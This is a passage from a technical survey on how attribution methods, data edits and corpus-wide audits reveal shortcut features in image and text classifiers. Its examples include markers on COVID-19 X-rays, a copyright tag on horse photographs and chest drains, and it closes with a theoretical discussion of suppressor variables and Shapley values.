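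DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset, which they expected to be safer, from positive and negative images taken in the same region of Spain. According to DeGrave's dissertation, a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second dataset. A network trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.70 on the first.

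The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did not generalise better. The published images might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers set out to pinpoint the spurious inputs after seeing performance fall. They used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, in this case COVID-negative ones from the training data. The resulting attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

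The team also trained a pair of image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The generators learned from the two groups of images, so their edits show differences a classifier could use. When the team ran its classifiers on the edited images, the predictions usually switched, so the classifiers must have been using at least some of the edited features.

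DeGrave and colleagues then tested particular suspicions by editing images directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's score rose by 13.85 in log odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the positive image's score fell by 5.63. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its score by 6.57.

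The external test had already shown that something failed to carry over, but not what. The attribution maps suggested what to edit, though some of their suggestions remain untested. DeGrave and colleagues argue that the highlighted diaphragm and heart reflect differences in how patients were positioned, but the edits they describe tested only the markers and the shoulders.

They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from both datasets. If either correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use it and still do well on the external test. Even the AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the network detected disease.

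*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays cropped to the lungs. The networks could still use differences between the data sources, so an attribution map confined to the lungs would not be enough to rule out that they did.

### Ink, chest drains and surgical instruments

Researchers have found other faults without attribution methods, by changing the suspected input or comparing groups of patients. One commercial skin cancer detector, approved for sale in Europe, relied partly on the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. According to DeGrave, investigators found this by comparing the system's outputs before and after they applied ink to patients' skin. The lesion was the same in both images, so the change in output confirmed that the system was using the ink.

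Skin-image collections also contain rulers, plasters and skin markings, which Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) list among the possible spurious inputs in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. Plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as evidence against cancer. In another collection, colour charts appeared only in images of harmless lesions. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, recount that researchers added the charts to images of malignant lesions, painted them out of images of harmless ones, and so confirmed that models used them.

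Chest drains cause a similar problem in models that detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing the condition, so its presence in an image reveals the diagnosis. DeGrave reports that researchers discovered models' reliance on drains by comparing subgroups of patients. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could miss the condition in an emergency department, where new patients do not yet have drains. The model might still pass a test at another hospital, because doctors there also use drains.

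Hill and colleagues (2024) reported models that predicted diet from knee X-rays. A knee X-ray shows no obvious sign of diet, so a reviewer should doubt a good score on such a task before looking at any attribution. The images may instead reveal something about the patient or the clinic that correlates with diet, but further tests would be needed to identify it.

The laparoscopy case, published in October 2026, also began with knowledge of how people work. During keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, a model can show where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous by classifying each pixel of the camera image as safe, dangerous or background. Protserov and colleagues reasoned that because experienced surgeons mostly keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light there, a model might learn to mark any area near an instrument or under bright light as safe. If a less experienced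 surgeon moved an instrument into a dangerous area, the model could mark that area as safe.

To test this for instruments, they selected 23 short video clips in which the instruments moved but the background hardly changed. They took 50 pairs of frames from each clip and measured how closely the model's predictions for the two frames agreed. To test the effect of lighting, they added a simulated bright spot to each test image in 50 different ways. When the spot fell inside the predicted safe zone, about 5% of the pixels the model had marked as dangerous could switch to safe.

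Protserov and colleagues conclude that both the instruments and the light influence the model. The lighting test gives clearer evidence because it changes only the image's brightness. In the video pairs, small movements of tissue could also alter the prediction, although the researchers chose frames to limit this. Collecting data more widely would not remove the correlation. The 2,627 images already came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but surgeons everywhere have reason to point their instruments and lights at where they intend to cut.

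### Editing X-rays to test a model

Researchers can put ink on skin to test a model, but they can't give a patient a disease for that purpose. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead edits an existing chest X-ray to add a finding named in a text prompt, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers used it to test models that score an X-ray for many findings at once. Such a model might learn that diseases often occur together, and then treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

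This test works only if the edits are accurate. Two radiology readers assessed 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. The system was less reliable at adding emphysema and small lung nodules (76% and 70%), so Cooke and colleagues left both out of the later tests.

The researchers then added one finding at a time to X-rays that showed no abnormality. In every public model they tested, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. Even in Ark+, the model least affected by unrelated findings, adding a lung mass raised scores by 20 to 58 percentile points.

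Not all of these changes are errors. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for which the researchers had requested some other finding, and in 92% of those for which they had requested fluid in the lungs. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on such an image could be right. This explanation is less convincing for hernia, since the readers rarely saw unrelated conditions that the researchers had not requested.

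Cooke and colleagues used attribution in a supporting role, comparing one model's maps before and after the edits. When the model raised its score for a finding that had not been added, the maps highlighted the added finding rather than the place where the predicted one would normally appear. Without the edited pairs, a reviewer might easily have missed this, because a highlighted lung mass looks like a medical reason to predict "pneumonia".

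### Why case reports give no rates

As far as the published accounts show, none of these image cases began with an attribution map. Attribution has led to discoveries elsewhere, including the newsgroup headers and a watermark on horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in an audit of a larger corpus. (The well-known husky and wolf model is a different matter, because Ribeiro and colleagues made it faulty on purpose to see whether people would notice.)

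The case reports show that models with excellent held-out scores can have serious faults, and that people sometimes find them. The reports are not enough to estimate how many faults reviewers miss, because that would require knowing how many faulty models reviewers had examined and passed. Someone who sees nothing odd in a model's attributions has little to publish, so ten published discoveries could come from twelve reviews or from a thousand.

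False alarms are just as hard to count. A reviewer may see a highlighted marker, swap it for another and find that the score hardly changes. That result is useful but makes a poor case report, so published cases will tend to be those in which the suspicion proved correct.

The results within a single study do not provide the missing rates either. DeGrave and colleagues saw performance fall in all ten network designs they tried, but they had deliberately looked for datasets in which the source of an image revealed the diagnosis. Their result therefore cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in medical classifiers in general.

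DeGrave notes that several groups published attribution maps with their COVID-19 models, but only one to three maps each. An audit later found that models built in much the same way relied on markers and patient position. The audit examined rebuilt models, so it does not prove that the original groups overlooked a fault, but it makes this likely.

Publication probably also favours faults that are easy to show, such as reliance on a metal token or a patch of violet ink. Zech and colleagues suspect that networks may also recognise hospitals from subtle differences in image processing or compression, which a reviewer could not see or easily name. The asthma rule was unusually easy to spot because it was written in words and contradicted what doctors knew. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed in the same data, and nobody can answer that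 from the rules it did find.

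## Corpus-wide audits: finding faults in the training data

Nobody can study thousands of attribution maps with equal care, so corpus-wide audits use software to choose, group or rank the material. A person then needs to inspect only a small part of it.

### Choosing which decisions to review

Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called submodular pick for a reviewer who has time to read only a few LIME explanations. LIME first explains a large number of decisions. The results form a table *W*, in which *Wᵢⱼ* is the size of word *j*'s contribution to decision *i*. The importance of a word across the corpus is

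*Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )*

The procedure looks for a small set of decisions *V* whose explanations cover as much of this importance as possible:

*c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, summed over the words that appear in at least one explanation in V*

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the procedure starts with the decision that covers the most, then repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a decision adds no more coverage to a large set than to a smaller set within it, so the procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

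Suppose four posts have explanations in which every listed word has a weight of 1. Posts 1 and 2 both list "Posting" and "Host", post 3 lists "church" and "Bible", and post 4 lists "Posting" and "God". The importance of "Posting" is √3, or 1.73, that of "Host" is √2, or 1.41, and each other word has an importance of 1. Post 1 covers a total importance of 3.15, so the procedure picks it first (post 2 would do equally well). Post 2 would then add nothing, post 4 would add 1 and post 3 would add 2, so the procedure picks post 3 second, which shows the reviewer new words instead of repeating the header words.

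Rare faults are still easier to miss. In a corpus of 1,000 posts, a word that contributes 1 to each of 220 decisions has an importance of 14.8, while a word that contributes 1 to each of ten has an importance of 3.2. The square root narrows the gap, but a reviewer who reads only a few explanations may never see the rarer word.

The procedure also needs features that recur across inputs, as the word "Posting" does across posts. A patch of pixels in one photograph has no exact counterpart in another.

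### Grouping attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by comparing whole attribution maps. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map for every image of one class, then shrinks the maps to small grids of equal size. The main experiments used 20 × 20 grids, with each cell holding the total relevance of the pixels it replaced. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

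SpRAy then builds a graph in which each map is a point. It links two maps if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps. Let *W* be the table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

*L = D − W*

The eigenvalues of *L* show how cleanly the graph separates into groups. If it consists of several groups with no links between them, *L* has exactly that many eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the reviewer looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, called an eigengap. (The experiments used a normalised version of *L*, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

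Suppose two maps highlight a horse, two highlight a corner of the picture, and each map is linked only to the other map of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros show that there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins one horse map to one corner map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and its signs separate the horse maps from the corner maps. With real data, an ordinary clustering algorithm uses several such eigenvectors to assign each map to a group, and a person then looks at examples from each group.

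### A copyright tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in several areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest. On horses, it was almost the same for both, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

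SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the other two, one for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape-format, it relied on a copyright tag near the bottom. The tag came from a single online source of horse pictures and appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test data.

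The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. The classifier no longer recognised a horse in a photograph after they removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

The researchers had already found this tag by reading individual maps, so the horse class tested whether SpRAy could recover a known fault. It could, and the horse class had the most suspicious eigenvalues of all 20 classes for this classifier. Grouping the photographs did not isolate the tag, which covers few pixels, and neither did grouping the neural network's maps, because the network did not use the tag. An auditor who examined the corpus only through that network could therefore have missed the tag, even though another classifier trained on the same photographs would learn to recognise horses by it.

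SpRAy revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the software extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. Aeroplane photographs often show plain sky, which produced smooth blue strips at the top and bottom. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted those strips.

The researchers then padded the same photographs in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On photographs without an aeroplane, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the score. The borders influenced the network, though it did not depend mainly on them. This fault arose when the software prepared the photographs, so an auditor who checked only the original files would not have found it.

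The horse photographs also show that comparing subgroups without looking at attributions can wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on a spurious input. Both classifiers recognised horses more often when a hurdle was present, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles. The neural network's attribution maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees.

### Searching ImageNet

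A person can read the eigenvalues of 20 classes by hand, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a single separability score. They divided the class's attribution maps into groups in several ways, measured how far apart the groups were compared with the spread inside each group, and averaged the results. Reviewers start with the classes that score highest.

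An audit using the image network VGG16 found a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks and two different watermarks on cartons, one of which also appeared in other classes. Some attribution maps for "stole", a kind of shawl, highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. Many laptop pictures showed the same computer, rendered from the same angle on a white background. A group of mountain bike pictures had a distinctive grey border and a watermark.

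A high score does not establish a fault. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 groups contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinct contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them. A reviewer who checked only the most distinct group would have missed this fault.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 others chosen at random, and judged which ones contained a suspicious feature. Among the top 20, the scores separated suspicious classes from the rest well. In the other two sets, the ranking was close to random, and even the lowest-scoring classes contained some suspicious features. These results support using the score to decide where to look first, but a low score does not show that a class is free of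 suspicious features. The check also depends on the researchers' own view of what belongs to a class.

They also tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, training ten networks on ten versions of the data, each with 20% of the examples of one digit coloured. SpRAy identified most of the cases where the network had learned to rely on the colour. It missed the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they were given the same colour. For the digit 1, the separability score was high, although the colour misled the network comparatively little.

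Another of their experiments suggests why auditors need more than a search for odd examples. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. A method that looks for outliers in a network's internal state did no better than chance at finding the marked pictures. The same method worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other objects and labelled them as aeroplanes. A dog labelled as an aeroplane is an outlier among aeroplanes, but an aeroplane with a grey patch produces an internal state similar to that of other aeroplanes. Most of the faults in this section are like the patched aeroplanes.

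Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet by breaking down the internal state behind each class score into components and having people inspect the images that activated each component most strongly. For suspicious components, they looked for images that contained the spurious feature without the object. For example, a network could predict "hummingbird" from a bird feeder with no bird. They collected such images for 100 classes, so other researchers can test their own networks for the same faults. This test is stronger evidence than a distinct group of maps, because it shows that the feature alone can produce the prediction.

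### The 2026 retest of SpRAy

In the horse photographs and the coloured digits, about a fifth of the class carried the mark. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on much rarer groups. They took four datasets in which they could control how often a spurious input appeared with each class, and drew 1,000 images from each. In one version of each dataset, the spurious input matched the class in 98% of images, leaving ten exceptions among the 500 images of each class. They tested whether SpRAy could separate those exceptions from the rest.

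The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to each group of exceptions and how many of those belonged there, calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report. The true size of each group was ten images.

| Task | Spurious input | Exceptions in one class | Exceptions in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 10 assigned, 10 correct | 11 assigned, 9 correct |
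| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 30 assigned, 6 correct | 12 assigned, 7 correct |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour tint from the hospital | No usable result | 11 assigned, 8 correct |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable result | No usable result |

Only the artificial squares gave consistently accurate groups. The results for smiling are too poor to use as labels, but they might still help someone find exceptions. Checking the 30 assigned images would find six of the ten exceptions, whereas 30 images drawn at random from the 500 would contain fewer than one on average.

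SpRAy may have failed on gender partly because the blond-hair classifiers did not rely on it much, which would leave little to find. These classifiers still got about 40% of their worst group right. Weak reliance cannot explain SpRAy's failure on a second version of the smiling data, in which the watermark's opacity varied freely in one class and was nearly always low in the other. That classifier got only 1% of its worst group right, yet SpRAy produced no usable groups.

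Delzer and Bender had expected better results with a watermark, given SpRAy's success with the horse tag. But the horse tag was either present or absent, while every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The maps may therefore have varied gradually, with no clear boundary between groups. The exceptions may also have been too few and too varied to form a group.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by something else. In the tissue data, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, which by chance all belonged to one class. In the blond-hair data, it tended to group faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because SpRAy did not find the input they had chosen. But the black bar did track the class in that sample, so a reviewer with no particular fault in mind might have found the result useful. Delzer and Bender had no labels for testing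 how much the classifiers relied on the bar.

Even the successful results took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew boundaries by hand. They also had to try computing the attributions at different layers of the network. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last layers worked best for most other datasets. Clear maps did not reliably lead to good groups. The researchers knew which spurious input they were looking for, so they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

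### Searching from a few known examples

A reviewer who has already found a few affected images can search for more like them. Pahde and colleagues do this with a concept activation vector, the direction in a network's internal state that TCAV also uses. They compute a direction *h* from images with and without the artefact, such as a plaster or a reflection. Every other image *x* then gets the score

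*s(x) = h · a(x)*

where *a*(*x*) is the network's internal state at the chosen layer. People inspect the images with the highest scores and correct their labels, and the software recalculates the direction. After a few rounds, the reviewer has a larger and more accurate list of affected images. For artefacts with a definite location, the same direction can also produce a map of where the artefact is.

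Pahde and colleagues applied this approach to four medical tasks: detecting melanoma, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts on X-rays, and heart disease from electrical recordings. They report finding both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in all four datasets.

This method does not need the affected images to form a cluster, which should help with rare faults, but a person or another method must first find a few of them. Pahde and colleagues find these by looking for unusual attributions or for unusual concepts inside the network. They reject single neurons as a general solution, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and several neurons can respond to the same thing. Methods that extract directions automatically may not find one that corresponds to the artefact.

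A direction can also mix the artefact with something medically relevant. In melanoma detection, for example, the network may represent the colours of a lesion together with natural differences in skin tone. Many high-scoring images could then lack the artefact, so people still have to check them.

### Tracing a decision to training examples

Influence functions look for the training examples behind a decision instead of the inputs. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique from statistics to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Training chooses parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss *L*, a measure of error, over *n* examples. If one example *z* received slightly more weight, the best parameters would shift slightly, and so would the loss on a test example *t*. The rate of change of that loss is

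*I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If *I* is positive, giving *z* more weight would increase the loss on *t*. Removing *z* and retraining would change the loss on *t* by about −*I*/*n*, so the formula estimates the effect of removing any example without retraining the model each time.

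As a simple example, suppose a model predicts a single number *θ* with the loss ½(*y* − *θ*)², and its training data are the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, where the 4 is a recording error. The best prediction is the average, 1, and *H* is 1. The gradient is 1 for a test value of 0 and −3 for the wrong training value, so the influence is 3. The formula predicts that removing the 4 would change the test loss by −0.75. The actual change would be −0.5, because the prediction would fall to 0 and the loss would fall from 0.5 to 0. The estimate is rough because removing one of four examples is a large change. It is usually closer when one example among thousands is removed.

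To look for wrong labels without choosing a test example, a reviewer can calculate each training example's influence on itself. Here it is −9 for the wrong value and −1 for each of the others. A large negative number means the model would do much worse on that example if it had not been trained on it, as often happens when a label contradicts the rest of the data. Koh and Liang randomly changed 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking emails in order of self-influence corrected more of the changed labels than checking the same number in random order. A correctly labelled but unusual email can also rank high, so a person has to decide which labels are wrong.

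The technique can also reveal a gap in a corpus. Koh and Liang took records of diabetic patients and removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital. This left four children, three of whom had returned. A model trained on these records to predict which patients would return wrongly predicted that many children in the test data would. When the researchers traced one of these errors, they found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patients.

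The formula is less reliable for neural networks because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that *H* can be inverted, and neither is guaranteed. Practical versions adjust *H*, and they approximate the calculation because *H* would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

Influence functions return training examples, so the reviewer still has to work out what the examples have in common. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied them to text, including the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models for this task often answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning is different. Highlighting individual words does not show this well, because the overlap is a relation between the sentences.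 Han and colleagues instead tested whether the model had learned this pattern from the data by measuring word overlap in the most influential training examples, which required them to suspect overlap beforehand.

### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model that learned from unlabelled data and turns each input into a list of numbers. A fault in that model can pass to every classifier built on it. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults. These models have no class score to explain, so the researchers attributed the similarity between two images to pairs of features, one from each image.

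Kauffmann and colleagues found, for example, that a model could treat two chest X-rays as similar because both carried written annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on such a model may use the annotations even if its developer chose the labelled images carefully, so an audit of the labelled data alone might miss the source of the problem. They also argue that the design of the learning method is a main cause of these faults. If so, cleaning the data would not always remove them.

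### Letting a language model name the fault

In most of the audits described so far, a person looks at a group of images and decides what they share. Some newer systems give part of this work to a language model. In *LADDER* (2024), Ghosh, Syed and colleagues compare images that a classifier gets right with images it gets wrong. Their system retrieves sentences that describe the difference, such as lines from radiology reports, and a language model uses them to propose causes of the errors. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the language model might propose that the errors occur in patients without a chest drain. The system then groups the images by the proposed feature and compares the classifier's accuracy across the groups.

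The comparison matters because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any set of images. But the comparison shows only that errors are more common in one group, which could have some other cause. The system also needs errors to start from. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the corpus had a drain, a classifier could rely on drains without making the errors that would reveal it. The language model can name only what the sentences describe, and a radiology report is unlikely to mention the padding at the edge of an image.

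### Auditing the data without explaining a model

An auditor can also look for risky inputs before anyone trains the classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, G-AUDIT, which ranks recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the hospital where a scan took place, by utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because the classifier could recognise it and would gain from using it.

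The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues shows why both measures matter. The hospital was highly detectable in all five of their training sets. In the two sets with the most unequal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured as entropy, by about 17%. In the set with equal rates, it didn't reduce uncertainty at all. Detectability alone would have flagged all five sets equally, although knowing the hospital would not have helped a network predict pneumonia in the balanced one.

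Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to skin-lesion images, medical notes and tables of intensive-care data. It works on all three because it does not depend on attribution maps. For the same reason, it can show that using an attribute would improve a classifier's performance on the data, but not that a particular classifier uses it. Some high-ranking attributes will also be legitimate predictors, as age often is for death in intensive care.

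G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. It could have flagged the hospital in the pneumonia data, but not the copyright tag on the horse photographs, unless someone had already noticed the tag and listed which pictures had it. SpRAy needs no such list, but it found the tag only through a classifier that had learned to use it.

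## Theory: what an attribution score does and does not prove

An attribution score can correctly show that a model relies on an irrelevant input without proving that the model has learned a spurious relation, though reviewers will usually conclude that it has. A good model sometimes needs an input that carries no information about the answer.

### A useful input that predicts nothing

Suppose the target *y* is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it, in equal numbers. Let *s* be normally distributed noise, independent of *y*, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The model receives two inputs, a blood test disturbed by the noise and a measurement of the noise alone:

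*x₁ = y + s*

*x₂ = s*

Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise:

*x₁ − x₂ = (y + s) − s = y*

The model *f* = *x₁* − *x₂* is therefore always right. A model that saw only *x₁* would be right about 63% of the time at best, and one that saw only *x₂* could do no better than guess. Statisticians call *x₂* a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the target but that a good model uses to cancel noise in another input. This example goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging led by Stefan Haufe. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a more general version.

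For a patient who has the disease and a noise value of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, so *x₁* contributes +4 to the score and *x₂* contributes −3. Deletion, interventional Shapley values, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation all give these two numbers. These methods disagreed about the two-word classifier because its words interacted, but here the inputs do not interact. A reviewer who found that several methods agreed would still not know why the classifier uses *x₂*.

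Another patient with the disease has noise of −3, so the inputs are −2 and −3, and the contributions are −2 and +3. The model appears to diagnose the disease despite the blood test result, purely because of an input unrelated to the disease. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a Clever Hans effect.

*x₂* is not spurious, because a spurious input predicts the target in the training data and *x₂* does not. Deleting *x₂* would lower accuracy over all patients from 100% to about 63%, and retraining on *x₁* alone could not recover the loss. For example, a healthy patient with noise of 3 has *x₁* = 2 and *x₂* = 3, and the model correctly outputs −1. Without *x₂*, it would output 2, a false diagnosis.

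*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen in a clinic. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between the sexes even if the disease is equally common in both, so an accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, wrongly distrust the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) extends the point to protected attributes in hiring, where a model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another input.

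Images can contain suppressors too. A watermark that appears equally often on photographs of cats and dogs doesn't on its own help to tell them apart, but a classifier might use it to work out what lies underneath. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting such a model would be unnecessary and could lower its accuracy, and that attribution alone cannot distinguish this case from reliance on a shortcut.

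Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input. In their earlier paper, Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial 8 × 8 images. Only pixels on the left carried information about the class, while a strong noise pattern covered the upper left and upper right corners. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME's scores separated the informative pixels from the rest with an AUC of only about 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation did somewhat better overall, but gave less importance to the corner with only signal than to the corner with only noise. The researchers built these images to contain suppressors and acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

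### Describing the model and describing the data

The score of −3 for *x₂* correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but Wilming and colleagues count it as an error because they require an important input to be statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues argue that attribution methods must meet this requirement if people are to use them to diagnose models and data. They list LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that don't meet it.

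Defenders of attribution can reply that a score may faithfully describe the model's computation without implying anything about the target. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better aim depends on the application. Even Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs strongly influence a model may help with debugging. The reply is a sound defence of the score, but it does not justify the reviewer's verdict, because calling an input spurious is a claim about the data as well as the model.

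The critics also question what it means for a model to "use" an input. If the noise rises from 3 to 4, both inputs rise with it and the output, *x₁* − *x₂*, stays at 1. If someone changes only the recorded value of *x₂* from 3 to 4, the output falls to 0. The attribution describes the second kind of change, which never happens in the data. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. This applies even to models that are easy to read, such as *x₁* − *x₂*.

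One remedy, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the example, *x₁* scores 1 and the suppressor, *x₂*, scores 0. But Pattern can flag an input the model ignores. If "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, they get the same score even when the model uses only "Posting". That would mislead someone reviewing the model, though it could help someone reviewing the corpus, who wants to find every word that tracks the class.

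Attributions are often checked by deleting the inputs with high scores and seeing whether the model gets worse, but this cannot settle the dispute either. Deleting *x₁* raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 10, and deleting the suppressor, *x₂*, raises it to 9, so a method does better on this check if it gives the suppressor a high score. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their general example. All of this also assumes an honest developer, since developers can deliberately make explanation methods give misleading results.

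### Shapley values when inputs are correlated

Shapley values also require a choice between describing the model and describing the data, which is made through the rule for filling in absent inputs. Interventional values, computed by filling in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, are +4 and −3 for the first patient.

Conditional values average the model's output over patients who share the values of the present inputs. Among patients with *x₁* = 4, those with the disease outnumber the healthy by about 2.4 to 1, so the average output is 0.42. Among patients with *x₂* = 3, the average output is 0, because the noise does not predict the disease. With both inputs present, the output is 1. Adding *x₁* first raises the average output by 0.42, and adding it second raises it by 1, so its attribution is the mean, 0.71. Adding *x₂* first raises it by 0, and adding it second raises it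 by 0.58, so its attribution is 0.29.

For the same patient and the same model, the score for *x₂* is therefore either −3 or +0.29. The conditional value is not zero because *x₂* becomes informative once *x₁* is known. A reading of 4 with noise of 3 means that the patient has the disease. Conditional values can therefore still give a suppressor a nonzero score, as Wilming and colleagues also show.

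Conditional values can change even when the model stays the same. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, a reading of 4 would almost always come from a patient with the disease. The conditional values would be about 1.00 and 0.00, while the interventional ones would still be +4 and −3. A reviewer who compared conditional values from two hospitals could mistake a difference between their patients for a difference between their models.

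Interventional values have a different weakness because they can rely on combinations of inputs that no real patient has. Keeping *x₁* = 4 and taking *x₂* = −3 from another patient produces an output of 7, although the output for a real patient is always 1 or −1. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where some filled-in examples lie far outside the training data and the model has to extrapolate. This is harmless for a linear model whose formula the reviewer knows. But a neural network may behave erratically on such combinations, and the attribution would include that behaviour even if it never affected a real decision.

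Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to interventional Shapley values in risk management because input combinations unlike real data can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large scores. For example, two such inputs might score +4 and −3 for an output of 1. A compromise is to fill in absent inputs only with combinations that resemble real data. Sundararajan and Najmi list at least four quantities called Shapley values, so a reviewer needs to know which one the software computes.

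### The impossibility theorem

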